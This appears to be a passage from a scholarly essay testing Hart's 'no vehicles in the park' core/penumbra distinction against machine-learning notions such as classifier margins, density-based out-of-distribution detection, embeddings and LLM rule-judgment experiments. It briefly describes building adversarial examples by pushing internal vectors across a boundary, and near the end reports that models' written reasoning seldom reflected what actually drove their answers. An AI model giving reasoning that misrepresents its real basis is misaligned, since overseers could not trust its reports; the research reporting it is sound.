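Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, shows how to build adversarial examples from a network's internal geometry. He took a small network trained to read handwritten digits and found images of 0 whose internal vectors lay near those of 2. He pushed these vectors just across the boundary, then searched for faint noise that had the same effect when added to the original image. The network classified the altered images as 2, though they still largely looked like 0. Training on the full spread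 of human answers may reduce this problem, since Peterson and colleagues report that networks trained this way were significantly more resistant to such attacks.

### Doubtful cases far from the line

Ordinary training can also give a doubtful case a large margin. Engineers usually attach a single correct label to each example and adjust the network to reduce a penalty. If the label is yes and the score is s, the usual penalty is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). It is 0.69 at a score of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by pushing the example further from the boundary, whether the example is a car or a bicycle labelled "vehicle".

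In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described an effect they named neural collapse, which occurs when training continues long after a network classifies all its training examples correctly. The last-layer vectors of each class move towards their average, and the averages of the different classes end up equally far from one another. A bicycle labelled "vehicle" in the training data would then have almost the same vector as the cars, and so almost the same margin. The effect is strongest for training examples, so a bicycle the network has never seen might still land nearer the boundary.

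Labels that record disagreement change what training aims at. If a share q of people say yes, the average penalty is lowest at

s = log(q / (1 − q)).

The log-odds of a yes are 0 if people split evenly, 2.2 if 90% say yes, and infinite only if everyone does. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on labels that recorded how people's answers split, then tested them on photographs held back from training. These networks were far less confident when wrong than networks trained on single labels, and only slightly less confident when right. For one type of network, VGG, further training on the split labels reduced a measure of mismatch with human answers to 0.34, compared with 0.54 after the same kind of training on single labels.

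The mismatch was almost the same, 0.35, when they trained the network on single labels drawn at random from people's answers. Percentages are evidently unnecessary as long as the labels disagree about as often as people do. When they instead gave every photograph in a category the same average spread of answers, the mismatch was 0.42, so information about which particular photographs are doubtful improves the network's match with people.

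Court records often don't show how close a case was to the line. If a court rules by five votes to four that an airplane is a vehicle, a data set of outcomes records "vehicle", just as it would after a unanimous ruling. Using the votes as labels would give a target score of log(5/4), or 0.22. This would be an improvement, but judges can vote the same way for different reasons, some of which may have nothing to do with the word.

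With labels like these, the margin of a training example mostly reproduces what people have already said about it. The margin becomes useful when it also predicts disagreement about cases that nobody has surveyed. Peterson and colleagues show that it can do this for photographs of the same ten categories, but it is much less certain whether it could for new kinds of legal cases.

### Boundaries that belong to a probe

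Most language models have no built-in classifier for "vehicle under the park rule". To look for a boundary inside one, a researcher usually trains a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. But a probe can find a boundary that has no effect on the model's answers.

Different probes may also have different boundaries. Suppose the clear vehicles cluster tightly around (2, 0) and the clear non-vehicles around (−2, 0). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) both separate the two groups perfectly. For a bicycle at (0.5, −1), the first gives a score of 0.5 (yes) and the second gives −0.5 (no). The probes differ only on this doubtful case, and the clear cases provide no reason to prefer either probe.

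Walker compared two ways of finding a direction from one digit to another in the same 64-number vectors:

1. A concept activation vector is the list of weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the two digits.
2. A concept boundary vector comes from pairs of nearby points on opposite sides of the boundary. Walker calculated the direction from one point to the other in each pair, then found a single direction as similar as possible to all of them.

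The two methods gave different directions. This is not very surprising, since Walker also shows in simple examples that a classifier's weights can rotate a fair way before it makes many more mistakes. An analyst who reports a case's margin from a probe should therefore say how much that margin changes under other probes that classify the clear cases equally well.

Walker measured how much a very small push along each direction changed the network's output scores. In almost all cases, the concept boundary vector raised the target digit's score more and lowered the original digit's score more. The network was small and the task simple, but the experiment shows why separating the examples is not enough to pass the use test.

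### Pushing a case across

The same kind of intervention could test a boundary for "vehicle". In the invented space at the start of this section, the car is at (6, 5) and has a margin of 4. The shortest path to the boundary is 4 units against the direction of the weights, to (3.6, 1.8), where the score is 3 × 3.6 + 4 × 1.8 − 18 = 0. In a real model, a researcher would move the car's internal vector slightly further than that, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the model's answer changed from yes to no. She would also need to try moves of the same length in random directions. If these changed the answer as often, the intervention would only show that damaging a representation disrupts the output.

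Lepori and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this type on two language models. They took a direction, such as the one from probable to impossible, multiplied it by five, and added it to the model's internal vectors while the model was completing a sentence. For "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 normally produced continuations such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". When they pushed it towards the impossible, it produced "new song" and "video game". But when they pushed Llama 3.2 towards the inconceivable, it still produced "bat" and "club" for "Someone hit the ball with a".

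They also measured how improbable each continuation was under the unmodified model. On average, the continuations became less probable as the push went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as expected if the model uses these directions. However, damage to the model would also make its output less probable, and the researchers compared the results only with no push. The direction towards the inconceivable may have been longer, which would have made that push stronger. Some continuations contained fragments of web code, which suggests that some damage occurred.

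The model's answer depends directly on which last-layer score is highest, so no experiment is needed there, but this shows only that the model uses the boundary to choose between yes and no. A model that always gives its top-scoring answer will say yes whether the margin is 0.05 or 5. If it samples its answer from the probabilities, it will say yes about 51% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. Neither method involves taking responsibility for a decision, as Hart's judge must, or looking for reasons that would help to make one. A better experiment would move the model's internal vector for a car towards the boundary without crossing it, then test whether the model starts reasoning about the rule's purpose.

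## Density: telling unfamiliar cases from unclear ones

A case can lie far from a classifier's boundary and still be unlike anything in the training data. Engineers detect such cases by estimating how densely training examples are packed around a point. Density could also mark Hart's distinction, if training examples are plentiful in the core and sparse in the penumbra. Hart gives this some support by describing plain cases as familiar ones that keep recurring. But bicycles are also common, and it is still unclear whether they count as vehicles under his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, so a case can be familiar without being clear.

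### Mahalanobis distance

A simple way to estimate density is to fit a bell-shaped distribution (a Gaussian) to the training examples and measure how far out a new case lies. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

M(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x is the new case's vector and μ is the average of the training vectors. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the examples vary in each dimension and how far the dimensions vary together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.

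In effect, the formula measures distance in units of the examples' own spread. Suppose vehicles have a standard deviation of 3 units in weight but only 1 in width, and the two are unrelated. A machine 3 units heavier than average is at distance 1, while a machine 3 units wider is at distance 3. Straight-line distance would be 3 for both because it assumes that clusters are spheres, as *ReMaD* (2026) explains. Under the Gaussian, density is proportional to e^(−M²/2), so it is 61% of its peak for the heavy machine and about 1% for the wide one.

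Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this distance to detect inputs unlike a classifier's training data:

1. They ran the training images through the classifier and recorded its internal vectors.
2. They averaged the vectors of each class and computed one covariance matrix for all classes together.
3. They measured each new image's distance from the nearest class average.
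4. They flagged the image as unfamiliar if the distance exceeded a threshold.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, Lee and colleagues' method flagged 90.9% of unfamiliar scenes on one network, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. The distance accounts for only part of the gain. In a test with photographs of house numbers, the distance alone flagged 54.5%, while the earlier method flagged 86.6%. The share rose to 96.4% after Lee and colleagues also made small calculated changes to each image and combined distances from several layers. Engineers choose the 95% figure by convention, so this kind of detector does not pass the boundary test.

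Detectors of this type are still among the strongest for image classifiers, according to *MahaVar* (2026). They are harder to apply to language models, because a text produces a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The standard method averages a text's token vectors and then computes the Mahalanobis distance. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a model trained to summarize BBC news. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar text looks more unusual than a random familiar one, where 50% is chance. It was 99.8% for chat dialogues but only 69.0% for news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Detecting unfamiliar news matters in practice, because such models sometimes summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

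Hofmann and colleagues blame the averaging. In their toy example, every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every odd text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate them. Averaging could hide the one strange detail in a description of a park case in the same way. Their own method, which gives tokens different weights, raised the score on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles to 97.5%.

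### Four kinds of case

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not find the penumbra, because whether a case is familiar and whether it is clear are separate matters:

| Case | Similar training examples | Do people agree about the rule? | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| a car | many | yes | high |
| a bicycle | many | no | high |
| a newly invented lorry | few | yes | low |
| a machine nobody foresaw | few | no | low |

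Density follows how familiar a case is (the second column), not how clearly the rule applies to it (the third). Equating density with clarity would wrongly put the bicycle in the core and the new lorry in the penumbra. The lorry might have no cab and steer with all six wheels, but nobody would doubt that the park rule covers it.

Only the last case resembles Waismann's open texture. Suppose an inventor builds a powered suit that lets the wearer run at 40 kilometres an hour. It carries a person as fast as a moped, but people put it on like clothing, and past use of "vehicle" does not determine whether it is one. The bicycle is an equally doubtful case, but not an unforeseen one.

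Low density may not identify even Waismann's own example, a strange substance that passes every existing test for gold. If the dimensions of the space recorded only those tests, the substance would lie in the middle of the gold samples, where density is highest.

A classifier's uncertainty about its answer is no substitute for low density as a sign that a case is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether an input is of a new kind. They tested classifiers on photographs to which several labels could apply, taken from the same collection as the training data. The classifiers were unusually uncertain about these photographs, as one would expect them to be about whether a bicycle is a vehicle. When the researchers used this uncertainty to separate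 them from photographs of new kinds of object, the AUROC was only about 60%.

### Density together with entropy

A better approach is to measure the two properties separately. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use density for unfamiliarity and the entropy of the classifier's output for ambiguity. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier divides its probability between the possible answers:

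H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each answer and Σ here means a sum over the answers. For a yes-or-no question, H is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.08 bits when they are 99% and 1%.

They first train an ordinary classifier, with a constraint described below. They then fit a Gaussian to each class of training vectors and sum the Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is, to get the density at any point. If the density is high, they use the entropy of the classifier's output to decide whether the case is clear or ambiguous. If it is low, they treat the case as unfamiliar and do not trust the classifier's answer.

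To test this, they built a data set called Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with ambiguous ones. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but for clothing it could take any value. Density separated clothing from digits, but the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped, as those of cars and bicycles should.

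The two measures also respond differently to more data. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on larger and larger parts of Dirty-MNIST, density rose while entropy stayed roughly the same. This difference resembles Choi's distinction between a lack of information and indeterminacy.

They also tested whether density could show which new examples are worth labelling. They trained a network on 20 labelled digits, then repeatedly added labels for five more from a pool in which ambiguous digits outnumbered clear ones by 60 to 1. When they chose the digits with the lowest density, the network reached 70% accuracy with 240 examples. When they chose those with the highest entropy, accuracy never rose above about 50%, presumably because this method kept selecting ambiguous digits. A court that wanted to learn where the public draws the line would need those ambiguous cases, because it would learn more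 from surveying people about bicycles than about an obscure make of lorry.

On a common test with photographs, density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for entropy and 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks. On a harder set of unfamiliar photographs, density reached only 59.4%, though entropy did no better than chance. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes the method and by default reports the two quantities separately, without a total.

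This method comes closer than any so far to passing the unfamiliarity test, since it can tell a bicycle from a new lorry. But it sorts the four kinds of case into only three groups, because the new lorry and the powered suit both receive low density, and the method ignores entropy when density is low. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that ambiguity in their sense is meaningful only for inputs that could have come from the training distribution. A person can still see that the lorry is a clear case by reasoning from what lorries do. The method can detect that a case is new, but not whether its newness makes it unclear whether the rule applies.

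### Unfamiliar cases that look familiar

The method also depends on the network giving unfamiliar inputs unfamiliar vectors, which training may not teach it to do. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so their vectors overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A network trained only to separate cars from pedestrians might likewise give the powered suit a pedestrian's vector.

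Mukhoti and colleagues call this problem feature collapse. They address it with the constraint on training, which keeps the distance between two vectors within fixed multiples of the distance between the original inputs. In two older types of network without the constraint, the densities for pictures of digits and clothing overlapped. The constraint should prevent very different pictures from sharing the same point, but it does not ensure that the distances match differences a lawyer would care about.

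Some unfamiliar groups even score as more familiar than the reference group. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, described texts by nine measurements of how a small language model's internal vectors change from layer to layer. He used harmless texts as the reference group and scored hateful texts by a version of the Mahalanobis distance. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated the two groups with an AUROC of 64.4% using these measurements. The distance had an AUROC of 44.4%, which is worse than chance.

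The reason is that the hateful texts had a more distant centre but a smaller spread. A group's average squared distance from a reference point is

(distance of the group's centre)² + (average squared distance of its members from that centre).

Suppose the known vehicles are centred on the reference point with a standard deviation of 4, so their average squared distance from it is 16. A new model of scooter is centred 3 units away, but the scooters are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10, so they seem more familiar than the known vehicles. This reversal did not occur in all of Saghir's tests; the distance ranked spam and attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards in the right direction.

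Distance scores can also reflect irrelevant properties of a text, such as its length. Another score that Saghir tested detected spam with an AUROC of 91.9%, but its AUROC fell to 53.0% when he compared only texts of similar length. A legal database would need the same check, because reports of difficult cases may be longer.

### Frequency as evidence of meaning

Lawyers have used a measure much like density without neural networks. In *Judging Ordinary Meaning*, Lee and Mouritsen treat ordinary meaning as an empirical question about which sense of a word is most likely in a given context. It therefore mattered to them that "airplane" and "bicycle" were missing from their list of words that accompany "vehicle" in current news text. Both words are also missing from their list for the 1950s, the decade of Hart's article.

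The news list does include "unmanned", "aerial" and "lunar", so by this evidence a lunar vehicle is more clearly a vehicle than a bicycle is. But writers who mean a bicycle usually say "bicycle" or "bike", so the scarcity of those words near "vehicle" does not show whether people would call a bicycle a vehicle if asked.

Gries and colleagues object that a thing's absence from a corpus does not settle whether it belongs to a category, and they designed their method to score things that do not appear in the corpus, such as the Segway. If absence settled the matter, no new invention could be a vehicle until people had written about it often enough. A new lorry would be outside the rule on the day it left the factory and inside it a few years later, even though neither the lorry nor what people mean by "vehicle" had changed.

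The results also depend on how analysts measure frequency. When Gries and colleagues counted words around "vehicle" in the 1950s texts, the most frequent were "the", "of" and "and". To get a useful list, analysts have to correct for how common each word is elsewhere, and they can do this in several ways.

In law, density can also mislead because people rarely go to court over the clearest cases. A database of judgments may therefore be dense around bicycles and sparse around cars. An analyst who identified the core with high density would then put bicycles in the core and cars in the penumbra.

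### Density depends on the coordinates

Even with unlimited data, the density at a point depends on the numbers used to describe it. Suppose a set of machines all weigh the same, and their speeds, as a fraction x of the fastest, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The density of x is then 1 everywhere. A second analyst records their energy of motion instead, which is proportional to the square of speed, so y = x². This loses no information, since either number can be worked out from the other. But the density of y is

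p(y) = 1 / (2√y).

A machine with x = 0.1 has y = 0.01, where the density is 5. A machine with x = 0.9 has y = 0.81, where the density is about 0.56. The two machines are equally typical in speed, but when the analyst records energy, the slower one is in a region nine times as dense, because squaring pushes the slow machines closer together and spreads out the fast ones.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem is general. Under mild conditions, one can change the coordinates, without losing information, to rank the points by density in almost any order, or even to make the density the same everywhere. They argue that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it is encoded, as density does.

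They also give an example that needs no change of coordinates. A few white pixels are scattered among many nearly black ones, and to a person the white pixels are the odd ones. But the dark pixels are spread over many shades, while the white ones are nearly identical, so both have the same density. One particular dark grey, which nobody would notice, has the lowest density.

The Mahalanobis distance is somewhat more robust, because it stays the same if one rotates the space or stretches it evenly along any direction. But it can change if one squares a feature. In the example of the machines, both are at a distance of 1.39 from the average speed, but if one uses energy, which depends on the square of speed, the slower machine is at 1.08 from the average and the faster one at 1.60.

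A trained network has fixed coordinates, so the density of its vectors is definite. But two networks could give identical answers to every question and still arrange the cases differently inside. If the bicycle lies in a dense region of one and a sparse region of the other, density cannot be what makes it doubtful.

Le Lan and Dinh think a ratio of two densities is more promising, one for ordinary cases and one for a chosen background of anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. But this method requires guessing how the anomalies are distributed, and open texture concerns cases that nobody can describe in advance.

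An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much such a guess can matter. They trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines and to put everything else in a third class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A legislature that added a clause about "other new machines" with only drones in mind could have similar trouble with the powered suit.

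### New cases in many dimensions

The convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all, could perhaps separate covered cases from new ones without using density. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a case lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside, so no one has to choose a threshold.

In high dimensions, almost every new case lies outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. Suppose an analyst describes 999 cases by independent measurements. On any one measurement, a new case has a 2 in 1,000 chance of setting a record high or low. With ten measurements, its chance of setting no records is about 98%, but with 1,000 it is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. A case that sets even one record is outside the hull, and many cases that set none are outside it too.

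Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation, where a new point falls inside the convex hull of the examples, almost never happens in more than 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples. For d = 100, this is about 11 trillion.

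Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They took the vectors that a network assigned to about a million training photographs and 100,000 test photographs, and kept only some of the 512 numbers in each. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs were inside the hull of the training set. With 20 numbers, 26% were inside, and with 30, only 1%. The test photographs were ordinary photographs from the same collection, and networks classify such photographs well. They conclude that whether a new case is inside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on it.

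The hull therefore cannot mark the edge of the core. Nearly every car that enters the park would count as a new case, because it differs slightly from all earlier cars in some combination of features. Hart's lawmakers could not foresee every combination, but most unforeseen combinations cause no difficulty.

How far outside the hull a case lies may be more informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classifiers have to extrapolate even in a space of 64 dimensions, but that the extent is "significant yet limited". Using that extent as a boundary would again require a threshold, and also a decision about which directions count. A car in a colour absent from the training photographs may lie as far outside the hull as the powered suit, but only the suit raises a question about the rule. Recognising this requires knowing that colour is irrelevant to a ban on vehicles.

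## Purpose and context: when the same object is judged differently

A car's colour is irrelevant to a ban on vehicles because it has no bearing on the likely reasons for the ban, such as noise or danger to pedestrians. The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in 1958, argued that people rely on a rule's likely reasons even in the clearest cases. If he was right, no measurement of the word "vehicle" alone can locate the core of the park rule.

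### Fuller's memorial truck

In Fuller's example, local patriots want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think it would be an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, and Fuller asks whether it falls in the core or the penumbra. His objection has four steps:

1. If the meaning of "vehicle" alone fixed the core, the rule would clearly forbid every standard vehicle, whatever the rule was for.
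2. A truck in perfect working order is a standard vehicle.
3. The rule does not clearly forbid the memorial.
4. So the meaning of "vehicle" alone does not fix the core.

The working engine matters to the second step because a rusted shell might not clearly count as a vehicle. Hart could then put it in the penumbra for much the same reason as the bicycle.

Fuller also explained why an ordinary car seems like a clear case even to someone who never thinks about purpose. A noisy car has to stay out whether the town wanted quiet or wanted to protect pedestrians, so nobody needs to ask which reason the town had. With the memorial truck, the possible reasons conflict, because it makes no noise and runs nobody over but may well spoil the view.

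Another of Fuller's examples is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, has nodded off sitting upright. A second has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the first is asleep, yet the second seems much more like the person the rule's makers had in mind.

Lawyers have since invented many variations on the park rule, and *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) mentions an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair. The stroller and the wheelchair are doubtful cases because they may not be vehicles. The ambulance is more like Fuller's truck, since it is clearly a vehicle and the doubt comes from what it is being used for.

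### Hart's side of the argument

Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, sees what looks like a strong consensus among theorists in Hart's favour on this exchange. Schauer defends Hart by first arguing that Fuller's example is puzzling only because the truck *is* a vehicle. If "vehicle" meant whatever the rule's purpose required, the memorial truck would not be a vehicle, and it would be no more puzzling than a marble statue. The conflict between the rule's words and its purpose therefore presupposes that the words have some meaning independent of that purpose.

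On this view, the rule's words clearly cover the truck, and the result may be bad. Schauer thinks legal systems can choose how far judges should follow the words in such cases. A system that values predictability, or that distrusts its judges, may accept some bad results to keep judges to the words. He does not side entirely with Hart, however. Jotwell's *Another Ride on Vehicles in the Park* (2010), a review of his article, notes that he finds both sides partly right and partly wrong.

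A legal definition can support Fuller's second step, that the truck is a vehicle, but it does not affect his third. Blackman (2010), in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, quotes a federal definition of "vehicle" that includes anything "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on land". He declares the matter settled, presumably in jest, and adds that skateboards and wheelchairs are vehicles too. A working truck on a pedestal is still capable of transport. If the town adopted this definition, the memorial's opponents could prove that the truck was a vehicle, but people could still doubt whether the town had meant to ban memorials.

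Another reply is to separate language from law, treating what the words cover and what someone ought to do as different questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on a law blog, discusses a case from Richard Fallon in which someone in the park has a heart attack and an ambulance arrives at the gate. One might say that the sign excludes the ambulance but that the gatekeeper should perhaps let it in anyway.

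Hart later made a partial concession in the introduction to his *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983). He distinguished whether a rule applies to a case from whether the conventions of language settle the matter. He accepted that an obvious or agreed purpose can make a rule determinate where its words leave a case open, and can show that a word has a different meaning in that rule than it has elsewhere.

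This leaves two cores to look for. One is the things people agree to call vehicles, and the other is the situations the rule settles once people consider its agreed purpose. The memorial truck is in the first core but arguably not in the second. A bicycle can be in the second but not the first if everyone knows that the town passed the rule after cyclists injured several children. The rule then plainly covers bicycles, even though people still disagree about whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

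### A word, a sentence or a case

A set of vectors could reveal one or another of these cores, depending on what each vector represents. A vector may represent a word alone, such as "truck", or a word in its sentence, such as "vehicles" in a particular bylaw. It may also represent a rule applied to a described case, including the rule's wording, its purpose and what happened.

A static embedding represents only the word, so it cannot account for Fuller's example. Choi's score for "truck" is the same whether the truck is speeding across the lawn or standing on a pedestal. Any cut-off that makes the speeding truck a clear case must also make the truck on the pedestal one.

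An analyst might try to avoid this by averaging the static vectors of all the words in a description. "A truck mounted on a pedestal as a memorial" would then probably lie nearer to statues than "a truck" does. But so would "a truck delivering a pedestal for a memorial", which has almost the same words and describes an ordinary truck driving into the park.

The wording of the rule can also change how clearly it covers the same object. As Tobia points out, "no cars, trucks, and other vehicles may enter the park" prohibits bicycles less clearly than "no skateboards, scooters, or any other vehicles may enter the park". Both rules use the word "vehicles", but the list before it suggests which kind the drafter meant. Lawyers call this way of reading a list *ejusdem generis*, "of the same kind".

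Averaging can imitate this effect. Suppose an invented static model has "vehicle" at (6, 4), "car" at (9, 2), "truck" at (9, 3), "skateboard" at (1, 8), "scooter" at (2, 6) and "bicycle" at (3, 7). The table treats each rule as the average of the things it names:

| Rule | Average | Distance from "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| no vehicles | (6, 4) | 4.2 |
| no cars, trucks, and other vehicles | (8, 3) | 6.4 |
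| no skateboards, scooters, or any other vehicles | (3, 6) | 1.0 |
| no vehicles except bicycles | (4.5, 5.5) | 2.1 |

The middle two rows agree with Tobia. The last row is badly wrong. The drafter named bicycles to exempt them, but naming them halved their distance from the ban, because an average doesn't capture how "except" changes the meaning of the words around it.

Context can even reverse which of two objects better fits a word. Tobia imagines a sentence that calls a wheelchair a useful vehicle for someone with a broken leg to get around a building. In that sentence, he suggests, "vehicle" covers crutches but not cars. On Choi's scale, however, "car" scores far higher than "crutches". A contextual model gives "vehicle" a different vector in the wheelchair sentence, so it could in principle get the new order right. But its vectors change with almost any change of wording, even an irrelevant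 one, so a different vector is no evidence that the model has captured the relevant feature of the context.

### "Flood" in an insurance policy

A real dispute over the word "flood" shows what contextual vectors can add. When the levees of New Orleans broke during Hurricane Katrina, many householders had insurance policies that excluded damage from "flood". They argued that the word might not cover water damage caused by human negligence, in this case by the Army Corps of Engineers. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, and held in 2007 that "flood" unambiguously meant any inundation, whatever its cause.

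In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2023) propose a cheaper method. They converted the policy's flood clause into a vector using a model's attention mechanism, which lets the words of a text affect one another's vectors. They then measured the clause's cosine distance from similarly worded phrases that named different causes, such as "flood caused by rainfall". Cosine distance is usually one minus cosine similarity, so a larger distance means the vectors are less alike. They found such results sensible but fragile, so they used ten leading embedding models rather than one.

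Floods caused by rainfall or a storm were closer to the clause than floods caused by joy or deforestation, which Arbel and Hoffman had included as checks. They conclude that common sentences about floods distinguish typical causes from atypical ones, but not natural causes from human ones. They think this supports the court.

Joy is a fair check, but deforestation isn't, because bare hillsides hold less water and clearing them can cause floods. A flood that follows deforestation is still a flood, just as a hearse is still a vehicle. If the distances mostly reflect how often people write about a cause, they measure typicality, but the court had to decide membership. The models had presumably also learned from a great deal of writing about Katrina, which could make failed levees look like a more normal cause of floods than they would have seemed to someone buying a policy before the storm.

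The method also has trouble with purpose. The Louisiana courts do not treat water from a burst main as an excluded flood. Arbel and Hoffman think their result challenges this, since linguistically a burst main causes a flood as much as anything else does. But an insurer may have a good reason to exclude the overflow of a river or canal, which can ruin thousands of policyholders at once, and little reason to exclude a burst pipe that soaks one street. As with the memorial truck, the word fits the burst main, but the reason for the rule may not apply.

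Arbel and Hoffman accept that the model offers no scientific way to decide when two texts are close enough to make a meaning unambiguous. Their vectors capture more context than Choi's, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

### How people and models weigh text and purpose

Psychological experiments can separate the two influences that Fuller's example brings into conflict. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used four rules, one of which was "no vehicles in the park". For each rule they wrote cases in which someone violates its text, its purpose, both or neither. A restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to stop noisy interruptions by unruly pets, gives these four:

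| Who enters the restaurant | Violates the text | Violates the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| a man with an unruly dog | yes | yes |
| a blind man with a well-trained guide dog | yes | no |
| a man with a naughty pet monkey | no | yes |
| colleagues meeting for dinner | no | no |

The guide dog corresponds to the memorial truck, and the monkey to the man with the blanket and pillow. In the first experiment, 115 people and four language models (Llama 3.2, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o) rated on a seven-point scale whether the person had broken the rule. The researchers ran each model 240 times, half with stories already on the web and half with matching new stories that could not have been in its training data. Each human participant also saw only one of the two sets.

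The table shows how many points higher the average rating was when the person had violated the text or the purpose:

| Effect | Original stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| text, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| text, models | 3.08 to 4.2 | 2.62 to 3.54 |
| purpose, models | 1.7 to 2.56 | 2.43 to 3.19 |

Purpose therefore made a substantial difference to the models' answers even on the new stories, and it had a significant effect on people's answers too. This is good evidence for part of Fuller's position, since people who only matched words to objects would have treated the guide dog like the unruly dog. But the large effect of text shows that people didn't judge by the rule's purpose alone.

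Nunes and colleagues had predicted no difference between the two matched sets, but text carried more weight on the original stories. They take this as a sign of competence, with people and models both reacting to a subtle difference in the stories that the researchers had missed. That is plausible, since people had no training data to remember. However, the difference was very small in people (about a fifth of a standard deviation) and larger in the models, so some memory of the published stories could have added to the effect in the models.

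A second experiment with four newer models varied the instructions and reversed the scale, and the effects of text and purpose persisted. Across these versions, the median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was about 0.91. This figure makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because text and purpose support the same answer in half of the cases, and a model that ignored purpose could get all of those right.

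Time also affects how much weight people give to text and purpose. In an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, which Nunes and colleagues reanalyse, some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Violating the rule's text raised the share who said "broke the rule" by 48 percentage points under time pressure and by 66 after the delay. Violating its purpose raised that share by 39 points under time pressure and by 24 after the delay. By subtraction, people in a hurry were about 9 points more likely to say the rule was broken in a case like the guide dog's than in one like the monkey's, and people who had waited were about 41 points more likely.

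If people first worked out the literal meaning and only then corrected it for purpose, we would expect purpose to matter more after the delay. The result therefore fits Fuller's view that purpose is involved from the start. But Hart's defenders can reply that people keep closer to the words when they have time to think, and judges usually have time.

The researchers also told the models to answer quickly or to reflect, although this did not change the computation behind each one-digit answer. When the person violated only the text of the rule, Claude 3 answered that they had broken it in 89% of the "quick" responses and 98% of the "reflective" ones, compared with 54% and 70% for Gemini Pro. Claude 3's answers to cases like the memorial truck were therefore nearly uniform, while Gemini Pro's were much closer to an even split.

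A last experiment varied how much effort five models released by July 2026 spent on reasoning before they answered. The amount of effort made no detectable difference for most of them, though in Claude Sonnet 5 the effect of text fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as effort increased. Nunes and colleagues also looked at a small sample of written reasoning. It was mostly about the text of the rule, even where only the purpose was violated, and seldom mentioned purpose. Since purpose clearly affected the answers, the written reasoning was a poor guide to what had produced them.

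### Measuring answers and vectors together

These experiments measured the models' answers but not the positions of cases in their internal representations. They therefore cannot show whether a model moves the guide dog towards a boundary, represents the purpose separately or does something else. An experiment on the park rule could keep the object fixed, vary the purpose, and measure both the answers and the positions.

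People and models would all receive the rule "no vehicles in the park" and the same working army truck. The researcher would vary the town's stated reason for the rule and what somebody does with the truck:

| Town's reason | What happens to the truck | Is it a vehicle? | Does it defeat the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise and danger | someone drives it through | yes | yes |
| noise and danger | someone mounts it on a pedestal | yes | no |
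| permanent clutter | someone drives it through | yes | no |
| permanent clutter | someone mounts it on a pedestal | yes | yes |

The final column reverses when the reason changes, so neither the word "truck" nor the word "pedestal" can produce the pattern alone. One group would say whether the truck is a vehicle, and another would say whether the rule forbids what happened. This would avoid the weakness of Rips's experiments, in which each participant answered every question about a story.

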